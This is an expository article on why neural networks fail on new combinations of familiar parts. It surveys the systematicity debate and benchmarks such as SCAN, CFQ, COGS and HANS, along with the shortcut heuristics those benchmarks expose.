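# Failure of neural networks on new combinations of known parts, and the bag-of-words and pattern-matching heuristics they rely on

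## Known parts, new combinations and the iid assumption

Compositional generalization is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts correctly. Someone who learns the invented verb "dax" immediately understands "dax twice", because "twice" means the same thing there as in "walk twice" or "sing twice". Neural networks (systems of many simple connected units whose connection strengths change during training) do this less reliably. A network can score near 100% on test data that resembles its training data, then fail when a test combines the same parts in new ways. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2018), the source of the "dax" example, reports this gap in networks that turned short written commands into actions.

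Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, call the basic parts of an example its atoms and a combination of them a compound. An atom may be a word, an attribute such as red, a rule of grammar or a single step in a calculation. Suppose a question-answering system trains on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" A fair test would ask "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" Every name, verb and question form in the test occurs equally often in training, and only the pairings are new. If the test also contained an unfamiliar film title, the system might answer wrongly just because it had never seen that title.

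A network can't be trained on every compound because there are too many. A thousand adjectives and a thousand nouns make a million pairs. If any of a thousand verbs can link one pair to another, as in "the tired plumber ignores the purple kite", there are 10<sup>15</sup> possible sentences. A training set of ten trillion different sentences would contain 1% of them. Each new noun adds a thousand more pairs. A learner that knows how adjectives modify nouns can interpret all of these once it learns the noun, whereas a learner that stores pairs has to see each one.

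Real text is just as sparse. Lake and Baroni point out that most sentences occur only once even in a large corpus, so most of the sentences that a neural machine translation system translates must be new to it. They take the success of these systems as a sign of strong generalization. Networks therefore do more than look up stored answers, but it is unclear how far from the training examples a new combination can be before they fail.

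### What a test score covers

Training adjusts a network's connection strengths, or weights, to reduce its average error on a sample of examples. For a network $f$ and a sample of $n$ inputs $x_i$ with correct answers $y_i$, that average is

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

where $\ell$ measures how wrong a single answer is. Low error on the sample alone could come from memorization, so developers usually set aside a random part of the data before training and score the network on that. The practice rests on the iid assumption ("independent and identically distributed"): training and test examples come independently from one and the same probability distribution. Test data from the training distribution are in-distribution; test data from a different one are out-of-distribution, or OOD.

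Under the iid assumption a large test set gives a good estimate of the network's expected error,

$$R(f) = \sum_{x} P(x)\,\ell(f(x), y(x)),$$

where $P(x)$ is the probability of drawing input $x$ and $y(x)$ is its correct answer. Each input counts in proportion to its probability. A compound with $P(x) = 0$ therefore counts for nothing, and a network could get every such compound wrong while its expected error stayed at exactly zero. Rare compounds are almost as well hidden. If some family of them makes up one example in 100,000, a network that fails on the whole family can still be 99.999% accurate, and a random test set of 10,000 examples will usually not contain a single one.

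Real-world settings rarely justify the assumption that a network will only receive inputs from its training distribution, according to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), a survey of failures that ordinary testing had missed. Failures on new combinations therefore matter in practice. Users ask for things nobody has asked for before, and the score on the random test set doesn't measure how well the network handles those requests.

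A small example shows how training data can leave open which rule a network learns. A network has to describe pictures of single objects, each red or blue and each a square or a circle. The training data contain many red squares, blue squares and red circles, but no blue circles. Here are two rules it might learn.

| Object | In the training data? | Name the colour, then the shape | Call every circle red; for squares, name the colour |
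|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | Yes | "red square" | "red square" |
| Blue square | Yes | "blue square" | "blue square" |
| Red circle | Yes | "red circle" | "red circle" |
| Blue circle | No | "blue circle" | "red circle" |

Both rules make no errors on the training data or on any iid test set, since that test set has no blue circles either. Adding another million pictures of the same three kinds of object would not favor one rule over the other. The training data does include blue objects and circles, but no object that is both.

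The same thing happens with numbers. Suppose the network must output a value for each object, and write that value as

$$f = a + b\cdot\text{blue} + c\cdot\text{circle} + d\cdot(\text{blue} \times \text{circle}),$$

with "blue" and "circle" equal to 1 or 0. Red squares fix $a$, blue squares then fix $b$, and red circles fix $c$. Nothing fixes $d$, because it matters only for blue circles. A learner that sets $d = 0$ treats the two attributes as separate contributions and adds them up, which is the compositional answer. But $d = 0$ is an assumption, and sometimes a false one: the meaning of "kick the bucket" does not come from kicking and buckets.

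When several rules fit the training data equally well, something other than the data must determine which one a network learns. Machine-learning researchers call a learner's built-in preferences its inductive bias. This bias comes from the network's architecture, the error measure and the procedure that adjusts the weights, and Geirhos and colleagues also include the choice of training examples. Whether a network handles the blue circle correctly depends on whether its bias favours the rule people intended, and theorists have derived conditions under which it does.

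### Shortcuts and bags of words

A shortcut, or heuristic, is a rule that gives right answers on the training distribution without computing what the task requires. "Call every circle red" is one example. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this by training a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels (the moons were smaller). The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters broke the link between object and position, so it had been using position. A star at the top left is a new compound of two familiar atoms, like the blue circle.

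The network could take this shortcut because it was fully connected. Each unit in such a network receives input from every unit in the layer before, so the network can easily tie its answer to particular places in the picture. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have taken this shortcut.

Collecting more natural data does not reliably remove the problem, because many of the correlations exist in the world. Cows mostly stand on grass, so a classifier that detects grass will do well on millions of ordinary photographs and miss a cow on a beach. Networks still generalize outside their training data, but sometimes in ways that no person intended. For example, some image classifiers confidently label abstract patterns as guitars. As Geirhos and colleagues admit, which rule counts as the solution and which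 as the shortcut depends on what people wanted from the task.

Bag-of-words behaviour, a recurring shortcut in work on language, means treating an input as an unordered set of words or concepts, so that "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" come out the same. This causes few errors in ordinary text, because the words alone usually make it clear who did what to whom.

Most of the experiments use recurrent networks or transformers. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and compresses everything so far into a single vector (a list of numbers), which it updates at each step. A transformer, the design behind current large language models, processes all positions in parallel, using information directly from other positions to compute each one. To find out what information a network's internal vectors hold, researchers often train a linear classifier on them, called a linear probe,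 while leaving the network unchanged.

### The dispute over symbols

The argument over whether networks can recombine what they know predates these experiments and goes back to the principle of compositionality. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) formulates it, the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its constituents determine the meaning of the whole. The principle would explain how people understand sentences they have never heard. Rudolf Carnap named it after his teacher Gottlob Frege, although Frege never explicitly stated it, as Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Frege to ChatGPT*.

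In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, turned this line of thought against connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with neural networks. They observed that the ability to understand some sentences comes with the ability to understand certain others, and called this systematicity. Any native speaker of English who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". A traveller who memorizes sentences from a phrase book might understand only one of them, since each entry can be memorized without the rest. The natural explanation is that native speakers build both sentences from the same parts by the same rules, and Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thoughts must have parts in the same way.

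Fodor and Pylyshyn described networks as nodes that excite or inhibit one another, where no node is a constituent of another in the way that "John" is a constituent of a sentence. A network that represents only one of two related thoughts is then as easy to build as one that represents both. If minds were such networks, minds with arbitrary gaps of this sort ("punctate" minds) should be common, but they seem not to exist. Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that a symbol system might run on a network, but they denied that a network could replace the symbol system as a theory of thinking.

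Connectionists replied in several ways. Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, objected that the argument proves too much: nothing in it exempts networks that implement a symbol system, and everyone agrees that those can handle structure. He traced the mistake to the kind of network under attack, in which each concept has its own fixed node. Such a network can represent a sentence only by switching on the nodes for its words, an unstructured sum that is the same for "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John". (This is the bag of words again.) A network that spreads each concept over many units can escape, because the pattern for "John" may vary with John's role. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky gave a recipe. Combine the vector for each word with a vector for its role by a tensor product, written $\otimes$, which multiplies every entry of one by every entry of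 the other, and then add up the results. With the verb left out, the two sentences become

$$\text{John}\otimes\text{lover} + \text{girl}\otimes\text{loved} \quad\text{and}\quad \text{girl}\otimes\text{lover} + \text{John}\otimes\text{loved},$$

and these sums differ.

Chalmers also ran an experiment on 125 active sentences, such as "John loves Michael", and their passive counterparts, using five possible words for each of three slots. One network learned to encode each sentence as a pattern over 13 units. A second network learned from 75 pairs to turn active patterns into passive ones without first decoding the words, and it got all 50 remaining sentences right. This is good evidence against the claim that a network must extract symbols before it can operate on structure, but it is weaker evidence of compositional generalization. Chalmers chose the 75 pairs at random, so the test was in-distribution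 and almost certainly contained no word in an unfamiliar slot. The first network had also already trained on all 250 sentences.

The philosopher Robert Hadley later distinguished levels of systematicity that help classify such results. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) revived these distinctions for modern tests in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*. A system is weakly systematic if it can handle new sentences in which every word is in a position it occupied somewhere in training. It is strongly systematic if it can also handle words in positions they never occupied in training. Chalmers's test required weak systematicity at most.

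In a further reply in 1990, Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin argued that it is not enough to show that a network can be systematic, because the task is to explain why minds have to be. Chalmers answered that a brain with different wiring might not be systematic either, and nobody concludes from this that brains cannot explain thought. Still, the same behaviour can have different explanations, as an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans shows. He imagined a language of ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred sentences. One speaker knows the twenty words and a rule for joining them, while another has memorized the meaning of each sentence separately, and nobody could tell them apart on those hundred sentences. Evans proposed teaching both speakers one sentence with a new name in it and seeing who can use that name with the other nine predicates, which is essentially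 the "dax" test.

A network's success on a test can be misleading if an easier strategy would also have passed. Vegner and colleagues add that failure can be misleading too, since a network may have well-structured representations that a later stage of processing does not use. This is one reason to examine a network's internal representations as well as its answers.

Researchers still disagree about how much of the 1988 challenge stands. Russin and colleagues think modern networks have plausibly overcome the behavioural half of the challenge, the prediction that networks would fail to recombine known parts. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) argues that they still lack human-like systematic compositionality. The sharpest recent exchange is about a transformer that Lake and Baroni presented in 2023 as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. They trained it on many small invented languages in which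 some words stand for coloured discs and others for operations such as "repeat three times". Given a few examples from a new language, the transformer had to interpret a longer string containing a colour word that the examples had shown only on its own.

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, tested the best-performing version on 100 more of these strings, chosen at random, each under every assignment of words to colours. The network was right every time on 51 strings and wrong every time on 25. Its training languages included operations that repeat a disc two to eight times, but it could not learn to repeat a disc once or nine times. When they retrained the model without any operations of length four, it could not reliably learn those either, although it had seen lengths three and five.

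These results are evidence against the claim that this training method produces systematic behaviour in general. They concern one specialized network with a tiny vocabulary and do not settle what a large language model can do. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would handle the new strings easily, but did not test this.

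## Train-test splits that hold out combinations

To test whether a network can recombine what it has learned, experimenters can choose some combinations in advance and keep them out of training. They usually write a small grammar that generates every example with its correct answer. They then move every example containing the chosen combinations to the test set and train on the rest, making sure that every part still occurs in training. For comparison, they train another copy of the network on a random split of the same data. If that copy does well, the task is learnable, and the gap between the two scores measures how much worse the network does on new combinations.

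The best-known experiments of this kind date from 2016 to 2021. Researchers trained fairly small networks on artificial data, because it is hard to know which combinations a training set of natural text contains. The scores apply to those networks, not to the large language models of 2026.

### SCAN and the verb "jump"

Lake and Baroni built SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands that a network has to translate into sequences of actions. For "jump opposite left and walk thrice", the correct output is

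`LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK`

"Opposite left" means turning left twice and then acting once, while "around left" means turning left and acting, four times in a row. The commands use only 13 words, the outputs use only six actions, and each command has exactly one correct output. Lake and Baroni tried 180 configurations of recurrent networks. The best overall was an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control how much it carries over from one step to the next.

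| Split | Commands kept for the test | Best network on that split | Best network overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | A random 20% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Length | All that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% | 13.8% |
| "Turn left" | All that combine "turn left" with other words | 90.3% | 90.0% |
| "Add jump" | All that combine "jump" with other words | 1.2% | 0.08% |

The random split is easier than it looks because the network mostly has to join familiar short commands in new pairs. SCAN makes its long commands by joining two shorter ones with "and" or "after". When Lake and Baroni cut the training set to 2% of all commands, about 420 of them, the network still got 54% of the others right, and with 4% it got 93%. Even in the 2% split, every short command in the test set, whether alone or as half of a longer one, had also occurred in training, eight times on average.

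On the length split, the networks failed partly because they ended their outputs too early. When Lake and Baroni forced each output to have the correct length, the best network's accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%. It still got only 22.8% of the longest commands right, those that required 48 actions.

The "add jump" split comes closest to the "dax" example. The training set contained every command for "walk", "run" and "look", but "jump" appeared only by itself. It made up about a tenth of all training presentations, so the network had plenty of practice with it. The network learned "walk twice", "run twice" and "look twice", but it could not carry out "jump twice".

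The network did much better on "turn left" than on "jump", although it saw neither inside a longer command during training. One explanation is that the training outputs contained left turns in many contexts, because commands such as "walk left" produce `LTURN WALK`, while `JUMP` appeared in only one output. The network's internal vectors fit this explanation. Lake and Baroni compared them by cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The cosine between "run" and "look" was 0.73, but between "jump" and its nearest neighbour, "run", it was only 0.15. The network had not grouped "jump" with the other verbs, so what it had learned about them did not carry over to "jump".

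A single bare command may give a learner little reason to treat "jump" as a verb like "walk", so Lake and Baroni added some longer "jump" commands to the training set. The network got 38.3% of the remaining commands right with eight of these added, 77.8% with 16, and 88.4% with 32. It did generalize from few examples, but gradually. A learner that had extracted the rule "to translate *x* twice, write the translation of *x* two times" would not need 32 examples to apply it to one more verb.

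The errors on the "turn left" split also don't look like those of a network that had learned a rule. In a typical run the network made 45 errors, all on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to something else. For example, it could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

Lake and Baroni saw the same weakness in a small English-to-French translation system. They added the sentence "I am daxy" to the training data 1,000 times, with the translation "je suis daxiste", and then tested eight other sentences, such as "you are daxy" and "he is not daxy". The system translated only one correctly, but it translated all eight correctly when "daxy" was replaced with "tired", which appeared in 80 different constructions in the training data.

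### Rearranging familiar words

The "add jump" result is imperfect evidence about composition. To pass, a network must first form a useful vector for a word it has seen in only one context, and it may fail at that step rather than at combining words it already knows. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a reply to Lake and Baroni, also argued that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalization.

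In *Rearranging the Familiar*, Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018) removed the problem by holding out only combinations whose individual words the network had learned well. They used the best overall LSTM from the earlier experiments and relied on a symmetry in SCAN, where "right" works exactly like "left".

| Phrase kept for the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| "Jump around right" | 98.43% |
| Any verb followed by "opposite right" | 47.62% |
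| Any verb followed directly by "right" | 23.49% |
| Any verb followed by "around right" | 2.46% |

The training set for the last of these splits had many commands like "walk right" and "jump around left". These were enough to work out "walk around right", but no example combined "around" with "right", and the network almost always failed. When it had seen "around right" with the other three verbs, it handled "jump around right" well. Difficulty learning new words therefore cannot explain all of the failure on SCAN. Length cannot be the whole explanation either, because the network also scored low on a verb followed directly by "right", and those phrases are shorter than many in the training set.

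Loula and colleagues then added the commands that contain "look around right", about 1,100 of them, to the training set, and the network became nearly perfect on "jump around right". When they added these commands a few at a time, accuracy reached 70% with 64 examples and peaked with 512. The network could transfer "around right" from one verb to another, but it could not compose the phrase from "around" and "right".

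The training data allowed for a language in which "around right" is an idiom, just as they left $d$ open for the blue circle. But every other command in SCAN is regular, and this network did not extend that regularity to "around right". According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), convolutional networks generalized better on SCAN than recurrent ones, although their errors were still unsystematic.

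### CFQ and compound divergence

Each SCAN split tests one hand-picked kind of novelty, such as a new verb, a longer output, or an unseen phrase. It is hard to tell which splits are more demanding, or whether a network that passes them all would pass a new one. Keysers and colleagues wanted a way to measure and maximize how new the combinations in a test set are.

The CFQ dataset contains 239,357 questions, mostly about films, such as "Did a male film director edit and direct M0 and M1?" (M0 and M1 stand for names.) The network has to translate each question into a query for Freebase, a public database of facts. A program generated the questions and queries by applying rules from a list of 443 and recorded every rule it used. For example, one rule supplies the word "directed", and another joins a verb phrase to its object.

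These rules are the atoms. The record for each question is a graph in which an arrow runs from one rule to another if the program could apply the second only after the first. The compounds are subgraphs of these graphs, ranging from two linked rules to most of a question. Since small subgraphs sit inside larger ones, Keysers and colleagues gave less weight to a subgraph that mostly occurs as part of the same larger one. If 60% of its occurrences lie inside one larger subgraph, its weight is at most 0.4. This keeps them from counting one pattern several times.

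To compare the training and test sets, they used the Chernoff coefficient, which measures how far two distributions overlap. For each compound, it multiplies a power of the training share by a power of the test share, and then it adds up the products:

$$C_\alpha = \sum_k p_k^{\alpha}\, q_k^{1-\alpha},$$

where $p_k$ is the share of compound $k$ in the training set and $q_k$ is its share in the test set. The coefficient is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they have no compound in common. Compound divergence is $1 - C_\alpha$ with $\alpha = 0.1$. Atom divergence is the same quantity computed on the rules, with $\alpha = 0.5$.

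Suppose there are just three compounds, with shares of 0.1, 0.9 and 0 in training and 0.5, 0 and 0.5 in the test. The second compound adds nothing to the sum because it is missing from the test set, and the third adds nothing because it is missing from training. This leaves the first:

$$\alpha = 0.1:\quad 1 - 0.1^{0.1}\times 0.5^{0.9} \approx 1 - 0.43 = 0.57$$

$$\alpha = 0.5:\quad 1 - 0.1^{0.5}\times 0.5^{0.5} \approx 1 - 0.22 = 0.78$$

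Keysers and colleagues chose the smaller $\alpha$ for compounds because they cared more about whether a compound occurs in training at all than about how often. If the first compound's training share rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the same test compounds are still new, but the divergence drops from 0.78 to 0.50 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and only from 0.57 to 0.50 at $\alpha = 0.1$. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the divergence approaches the share of the test distribution made up of compounds absent from training, which is 0.5 in both cases. For atoms, they wanted the frequencies to match, so they weighted the two distributions equally.

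A greedy algorithm builds the split. It starts with empty training and test sets and adds examples to them in turn, each time picking the example that keeps the two divergences closest to their targets. It occasionally removes an example, so that an unlucky early choice doesn't spoil the result. For their hardest splits, Keysers and colleagues kept atom divergence at or below 0.02 and made compound divergence as high as possible, about 0.7. For a random split of CFQ, both divergences are zero to three decimal places. Even in the hard splits, random samples of training and test questions look much the same.

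Keysers and colleagues tested an LSTM with attention (a mechanism that lets the network draw on any input word while it writes the output), a transformer, and a universal transformer, which uses the same weights in every layer. They trained each model on about 96,000 CFQ questions or on about 8,000 commands from SCAN, which they regenerated so that they could track its rules.

| Network | CFQ, random split | CFQ, maximum divergence | SCAN, random split | SCAN, maximum divergence |
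|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4% | 14.9% | 99.9% | 6.1% |
| Transformer | 98.5% | 17.9% | 100.0% | 1.1% |
| Universal transformer | 98.0% | 18.9% | 99.9% | 1.2% |

They also built splits with intermediate divergences, and accuracy fell steadily as divergence rose. On CFQ, compound divergence explained most of the variation in accuracy between splits, with an $R^2$ of 0.81 to 0.88 depending on the network. Differences in length between training and test examples had an $R^2$ of only 0.11 to 0.22. On SCAN, which has just 38 rules, accuracy stayed close to 100% until divergence reached about 0.2. The gains from more training data on CFQ had flattened considerably by about 80,000 questions, so more data of the same kind seemed unlikely to close the gap.

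The usual mistake was to leave something out. On one of the hard splits, the networks dropped at least one clause from the query in 43% to 49% of all test questions. For example, the correct query for the question about the male film director must include that he directed M0, directed M1, edited M0 and edited M1, but one wrong output left out "edited M1". The training set had 1,432 questions of the form "Did X do this and that to Y?" and 909 of the form "Did X do this to Y and Z?", but none that combined two verbs with two objects. All three networks got this question wrong every time they were retrained.

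The measure depends on how the dataset's designers divided the examples into rules, and it does not account for how similar a new compound is to an old one. Its strong correlation with accuracy on CFQ and SCAN also may not hold when the data are varied in other ways. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) describes altered versions of SCAN in which higher compound divergence went with higher accuracy.

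The older "add jump" split has an atom divergence of 0.08, four times the limit that Keysers and colleagues set for their own splits. So it changes how often the atoms occur as well as how they combine, which supports the doubts about it.

### COGS: new positions and new structures

A split that maximizes a statistic may not correspond to any difference that a linguist would recognize. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, made this criticism of CFQ and went back to choosing the gaps by hand, this time on the basis of what people are known to do with language. Their networks had to translate English sentences into logical formulas. "A hedgehog ate the cake" becomes

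`*cake(x4); hedgehog(x1) AND eat.agent(x2, x1) AND eat.theme(x2, x4)`

Each number gives a word's position in the sentence, counting from zero, and the asterisk stands for "the". The formula describes an eating event in which the hedgehog is the agent (the eater) and the cake is the theme (the thing eaten).

The 24,155 training examples have systematic gaps, and the test set covers them with 21 kinds of case, each with 1,000 sentences. Eighteen of these require lexical generalization, the use of a known word in a new position. For instance, "hedgehog" occurs in training only as a subject, and the test includes "The baby liked the hedgehog". "Shark" occurs in training only as a one-word example. A verb such as "bless" may occur in training only in the active voice and then appear in the test in the passive, as in "A muffin was blessed".

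The other three kinds of case require structural generalization, the use of a known phrase structure in a new position:

- In training, phrases like "the cake on the plate" occur only as objects. In the test they are subjects, as in "The cake on the table burned".
- Clauses inside clauses, as in "Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced", go at most two levels deep in training and from three to twelve levels deep in the test.
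- Chains of prepositional phrases, as in "the ball in the bottle on the table", get deeper in the same way.

The networks scored between 96% and 99% on ordinary test sentences. On sentences with the held-out combinations, a transformer averaged 35%, an LSTM 32%, and an LSTM that reads the sentence in both directions 16%. Accuracy was at or near zero on the structural cases. It was higher on the lexical cases but varied widely, except that every transformer got nearly all the active-to-passive sentences right.

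*Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) suggests that the divide arises because a network can pass the lexical cases by learning to fill the slots of fixed templates. In "The baby liked the hedgehog", only the word in the slot is new, whereas "The cake on the table burned" needs a template absent from the training data. Kim and Linzen found that raising the number of introductory examples for each word from one to 100 helped considerably, but only with the lexical cases. Making the transformer five times larger did not help.

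The results on deep sentences are harder to interpret, because these sentences are also long and their formulas contain more numbered variables than any formula in training. Kim and Linzen checked whether the numbering caused the errors and found that only 0.5% of them had the right structure with the wrong numbers. In 90.3%, the network stopped too early. The transformer also struggled with length on familiar sentence types, getting only 13% of the ordinary test sentences right when the correct output was longer than 95 tokens (the units in which a network reads and writes). So its failure on deep sentences isn't clear evidence that it cannot nest one clause inside another. The burning cake example is easier to interpret, because it requires neither unusual length nor unusual depth.

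### Colours and shapes in images

The earliest of these tests came from *CLEVR* (2016), which introduced computer-generated pictures of simple objects, with questions such as "What color is the thing right of the red sphere?" In its test of new combinations, now called CLEVR-CoGenT, every cube in the training scenes is gray, blue, brown or yellow, and every cylinder is red, green, purple or cyan. The test scenes swap the two palettes. Spheres can have any of the eight colors in both sets of scenes.

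The strongest network in the original experiments correctly named the colours of 85% of cubes and cylinders when the palettes stayed the same, and 51% when they were swapped. Its performance on spheres hardly changed, so it could still recognize all eight colours. Its accuracy on the material of cubes and cylinders (rubber or metal) fell only from 90% to 81%. The network had evidently tied colour to shape, but not completely, because a network that always chose from each shape's training palette would have scored zero on the swapped objects.

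Better networks narrowed the gap but did not close it. The network in *Transparency by Design* (2018) answered 98.8% of all questions correctly with the original palettes and 75.4% with the swapped ones. After further training on 3,000 pictures with the swapped palettes, it scored more than 96% on both. This modest amount of data was enough to break the link between colour and shape, but those pictures contained the combinations that the test had held out.

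### How much the training settings mattered

Most of these benchmarks were published with scores for standard networks. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) showed in *The Devil is in the Detail* that several of these scores, which many readers had taken as a measure of what such networks can do, were far too low. The experimenters had often copied their settings from machine translation, and those settings suited the new tasks badly.

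One cause of the low score was early stopping. To avoid overtraining, developers often hold back some validation data and end training when performance on it stops improving. Kim and Linzen did this with validation data from the training distribution. But a network reaches nearly 100% on such data early in training, and its performance on new combinations can keep rising long afterward. When Csordás and colleagues switched off early stopping in the original COGS code and changed nothing else, the transformer's score rose from 35% to 65%. A few more adjustments raised it to 81%.

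None of this showed in the validation scores. Csordás and colleagues compared three ways of scaling the vectors that represent words and positions. On COGS, all three networks scored 100% on in-distribution validation data, but 78%, 62% and 80% on new combinations. In the original setup, changing the random seed, which determines the network's starting weights and the order of the examples, could lower the generalization score to 2.5%. This is the same problem as the two rules for naming coloured shapes, but in a real network, where incidental details of training decided the outcome.

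Changing how a transformer represents word order also improved results. The standard method attaches a code for each word's absolute position, such as "23rd". A network that has never written a 23rd action may learn to stop at the 22nd. Relative position codes instead represent how far apart two words are, which works the same way anywhere in a sequence. Universal transformers also helped on some tasks. They use the same weights in every layer, so an operation they learn is available in every layer. An ordinary transformer has different weights in each layer, so it may learn an operation in one layer and be unable to apply it in another.

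| Test | Earlier transformer score | Best score of Csordás and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| COGS, new combinations | 35% | 81% |
| PCFG, new combinations of list operations | 72% | 96% |
| PCFG, longer sequences | 50% | 85% |
| SCAN, outputs of more than 26 actions | 0% | 100% |
| CFQ, maximum divergence | 19% | 20% |

(PCFG is a set of tasks from *Compositionality decomposed* in which a network carries out operations such as copying and reversing a list.)

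These results show that standard transformers can do much better than the original scores on COGS and PCFG. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that most of the benchmarks have no separate validation set of new combinations, so anyone looking for better settings has to use the test scores and may overfit to them. But this can't explain the improvement from 35% to 65% on COGS, because it came from a single, well-motivated change.

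Keysers and colleagues had deliberately avoided tuning on new combinations because, they argued, it leaks information about the test. The experimenter then learns whether some version of an architecture can generalize in one particular way, rather than how a model will cope with a distribution it was not prepared for. Csordás and colleagues replied, in effect, that a random split cannot guide development when every network scores 100% on it, and they called for validation sets of new combinations. The low scores show what developers get if they rely on in-distribution validation, which was common practice, while the higher scores show what the same kind of network can learn.

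However, better settings made almost no difference on the maximum-divergence splits of CFQ. They also solved less of SCAN than the table suggests. In the original length split, which limits training examples to 22 actions, 80% of the test commands contain a combination that is missing from training. Raising the limit to 26 removes this difficulty, so the split tests only greater length. At the original limit, the improved transformers scored 20%, the score a network would get if it handled length perfectly but failed on every missing combination. Csordás and colleagues concluded that their models had difficulty with unseen compositions of rules.

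In COGS, 18 of the 21 kinds of test case are lexical, so a network could score 86% while failing all the structural ones. An average of 81% is therefore no evidence of structural generalization. When Moisio and colleagues trained a transformer on the original COGS data in 2026, it still scored 0% on sentences like "The cake on the table burned".

### Competing explanations for one failure

A held-out split can show that a particular network, trained in a particular way, fails on particular combinations, but not why it fails. Even the score of 0% on the burning cake has at least four possible explanations.

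Kim and Linzen attributed the failures to the networks and concluded that higher accuracy would require a stronger built-in bias towards sentence structure than transformers and LSTMs have. They suggested networks whose connections follow the branches of a grammatical tree. Their conclusion is hard to judge from the erratic scores on COGS, since an architecture that fails under one set of training choices may succeed under another.

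A second explanation is that the training data do not contain enough information. Atticus Geiger and colleagues argued in 2019 that a test is fair only if training shows each operation applied to every kind of input it will meet. By this standard, COGS is unfair, because nothing in the training set shows that a phrase like "the cake on the table" can be a subject. Moisio and colleagues answer that people readily understand sentences whose subjects have a structure they have never come across, so we can reasonably expect the same of a network. But people have had years of exposure to a language, while these networks were trained on only about 24,000 examples. The comparison is therefore a better reason to keep the test as a goal than to blame the architecture when a network fails it.

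The output notation might also cause some of the failures. COGS numbers its variables by word position, and in training a phrase like "on the plate" always comes late in the sentence. The network therefore never has to attach such a phrase to a low-numbered variable, and it may have learned never to do so. It could have interpreted the sentence correctly and still be unable to write the formula. *ReCOGS* (2023) argues that such incidental details strongly affect the scores and tests this on modified versions of the data.

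Moisio and colleagues mostly blame a lack of variety in the training data. COGS has about 400 nouns but only three ways of building a noun phrase, so a network sees plenty of evidence that nouns are interchangeable but very little that noun phrases are. If they are right, structural generalization is not inherently harder for a transformer than lexical generalization. All four explanations predict the same failure on the original split, so choosing between them requires experiments that change the network, the notation and the training data one at a time.

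## Tests of word order in text models

A network may treat a sentence as a bag of words instead of working out how its parts fit together. To test for this, researchers write sentences on which a suspected heuristic gives the wrong answer and check whether the network gives the same answer, or they scramble the words of ordinary sentences and check whether the network's answer changes.

Most of these tests used BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, or a closely related model. BERT first learns to fill in missing words in a large body of text, a stage called pretraining. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on examples of a single task.

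### Sentences on which word overlap fails

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis). A premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is. They suspected that networks answer "entailment" whenever one of three conditions holds:

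| Heuristic | Condition for answering "entailment" | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Every word of the hypothesis is in the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | The hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | The hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

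All three examples meet the condition, and the right answer for each is "non-entailment". The conditions are nested because a constituent is always a subsequence, and a subsequence always overlaps completely.

The overlap rule is easy to work through by hand. Let $W(P)$ and $W(H)$ be the sets of different words in the premise and the hypothesis, and compute

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|W(P)\cap W(H)|}{|W(H)|}.$$

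For the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor", $W(P)$ is {the, doctor, was, paid, by, actor}. The hypothesis "The actor paid the doctor" has the words {the, actor, paid, doctor}, so its overlap is 4/4 and the rule correctly answers "entailment". The hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor" has the same four words, so the rule again answers "entailment", which is wrong. A different threshold would not help, because any rule that uses only the two sets of words gives both hypotheses the same answer.

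A network could easily learn this rule from MultiNLI, a standard training set of 392,702 inference pairs. In 2,419 of them, every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, and the answer is entailment in all but 261 of those (89%). About half of the exceptions have a negation only in the premise, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a network can get them right with a second shortcut that treats a negation in just one of the sentences as a sign of contradiction. Getting all the other exceptions wrong would lower its accuracy on the training set by only about 0.03 percentage points.

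To test for the heuristics, McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. Each heuristic gives the right answer on half of its pairs and the wrong answer on the rest. The researchers chose the vocabulary so that plausibility would not reveal the answer. For example, a doctor and an actor could each plausibly pay the other. Where an item depended on a verb's grammar, they used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MultiNLI in each relevant construction.

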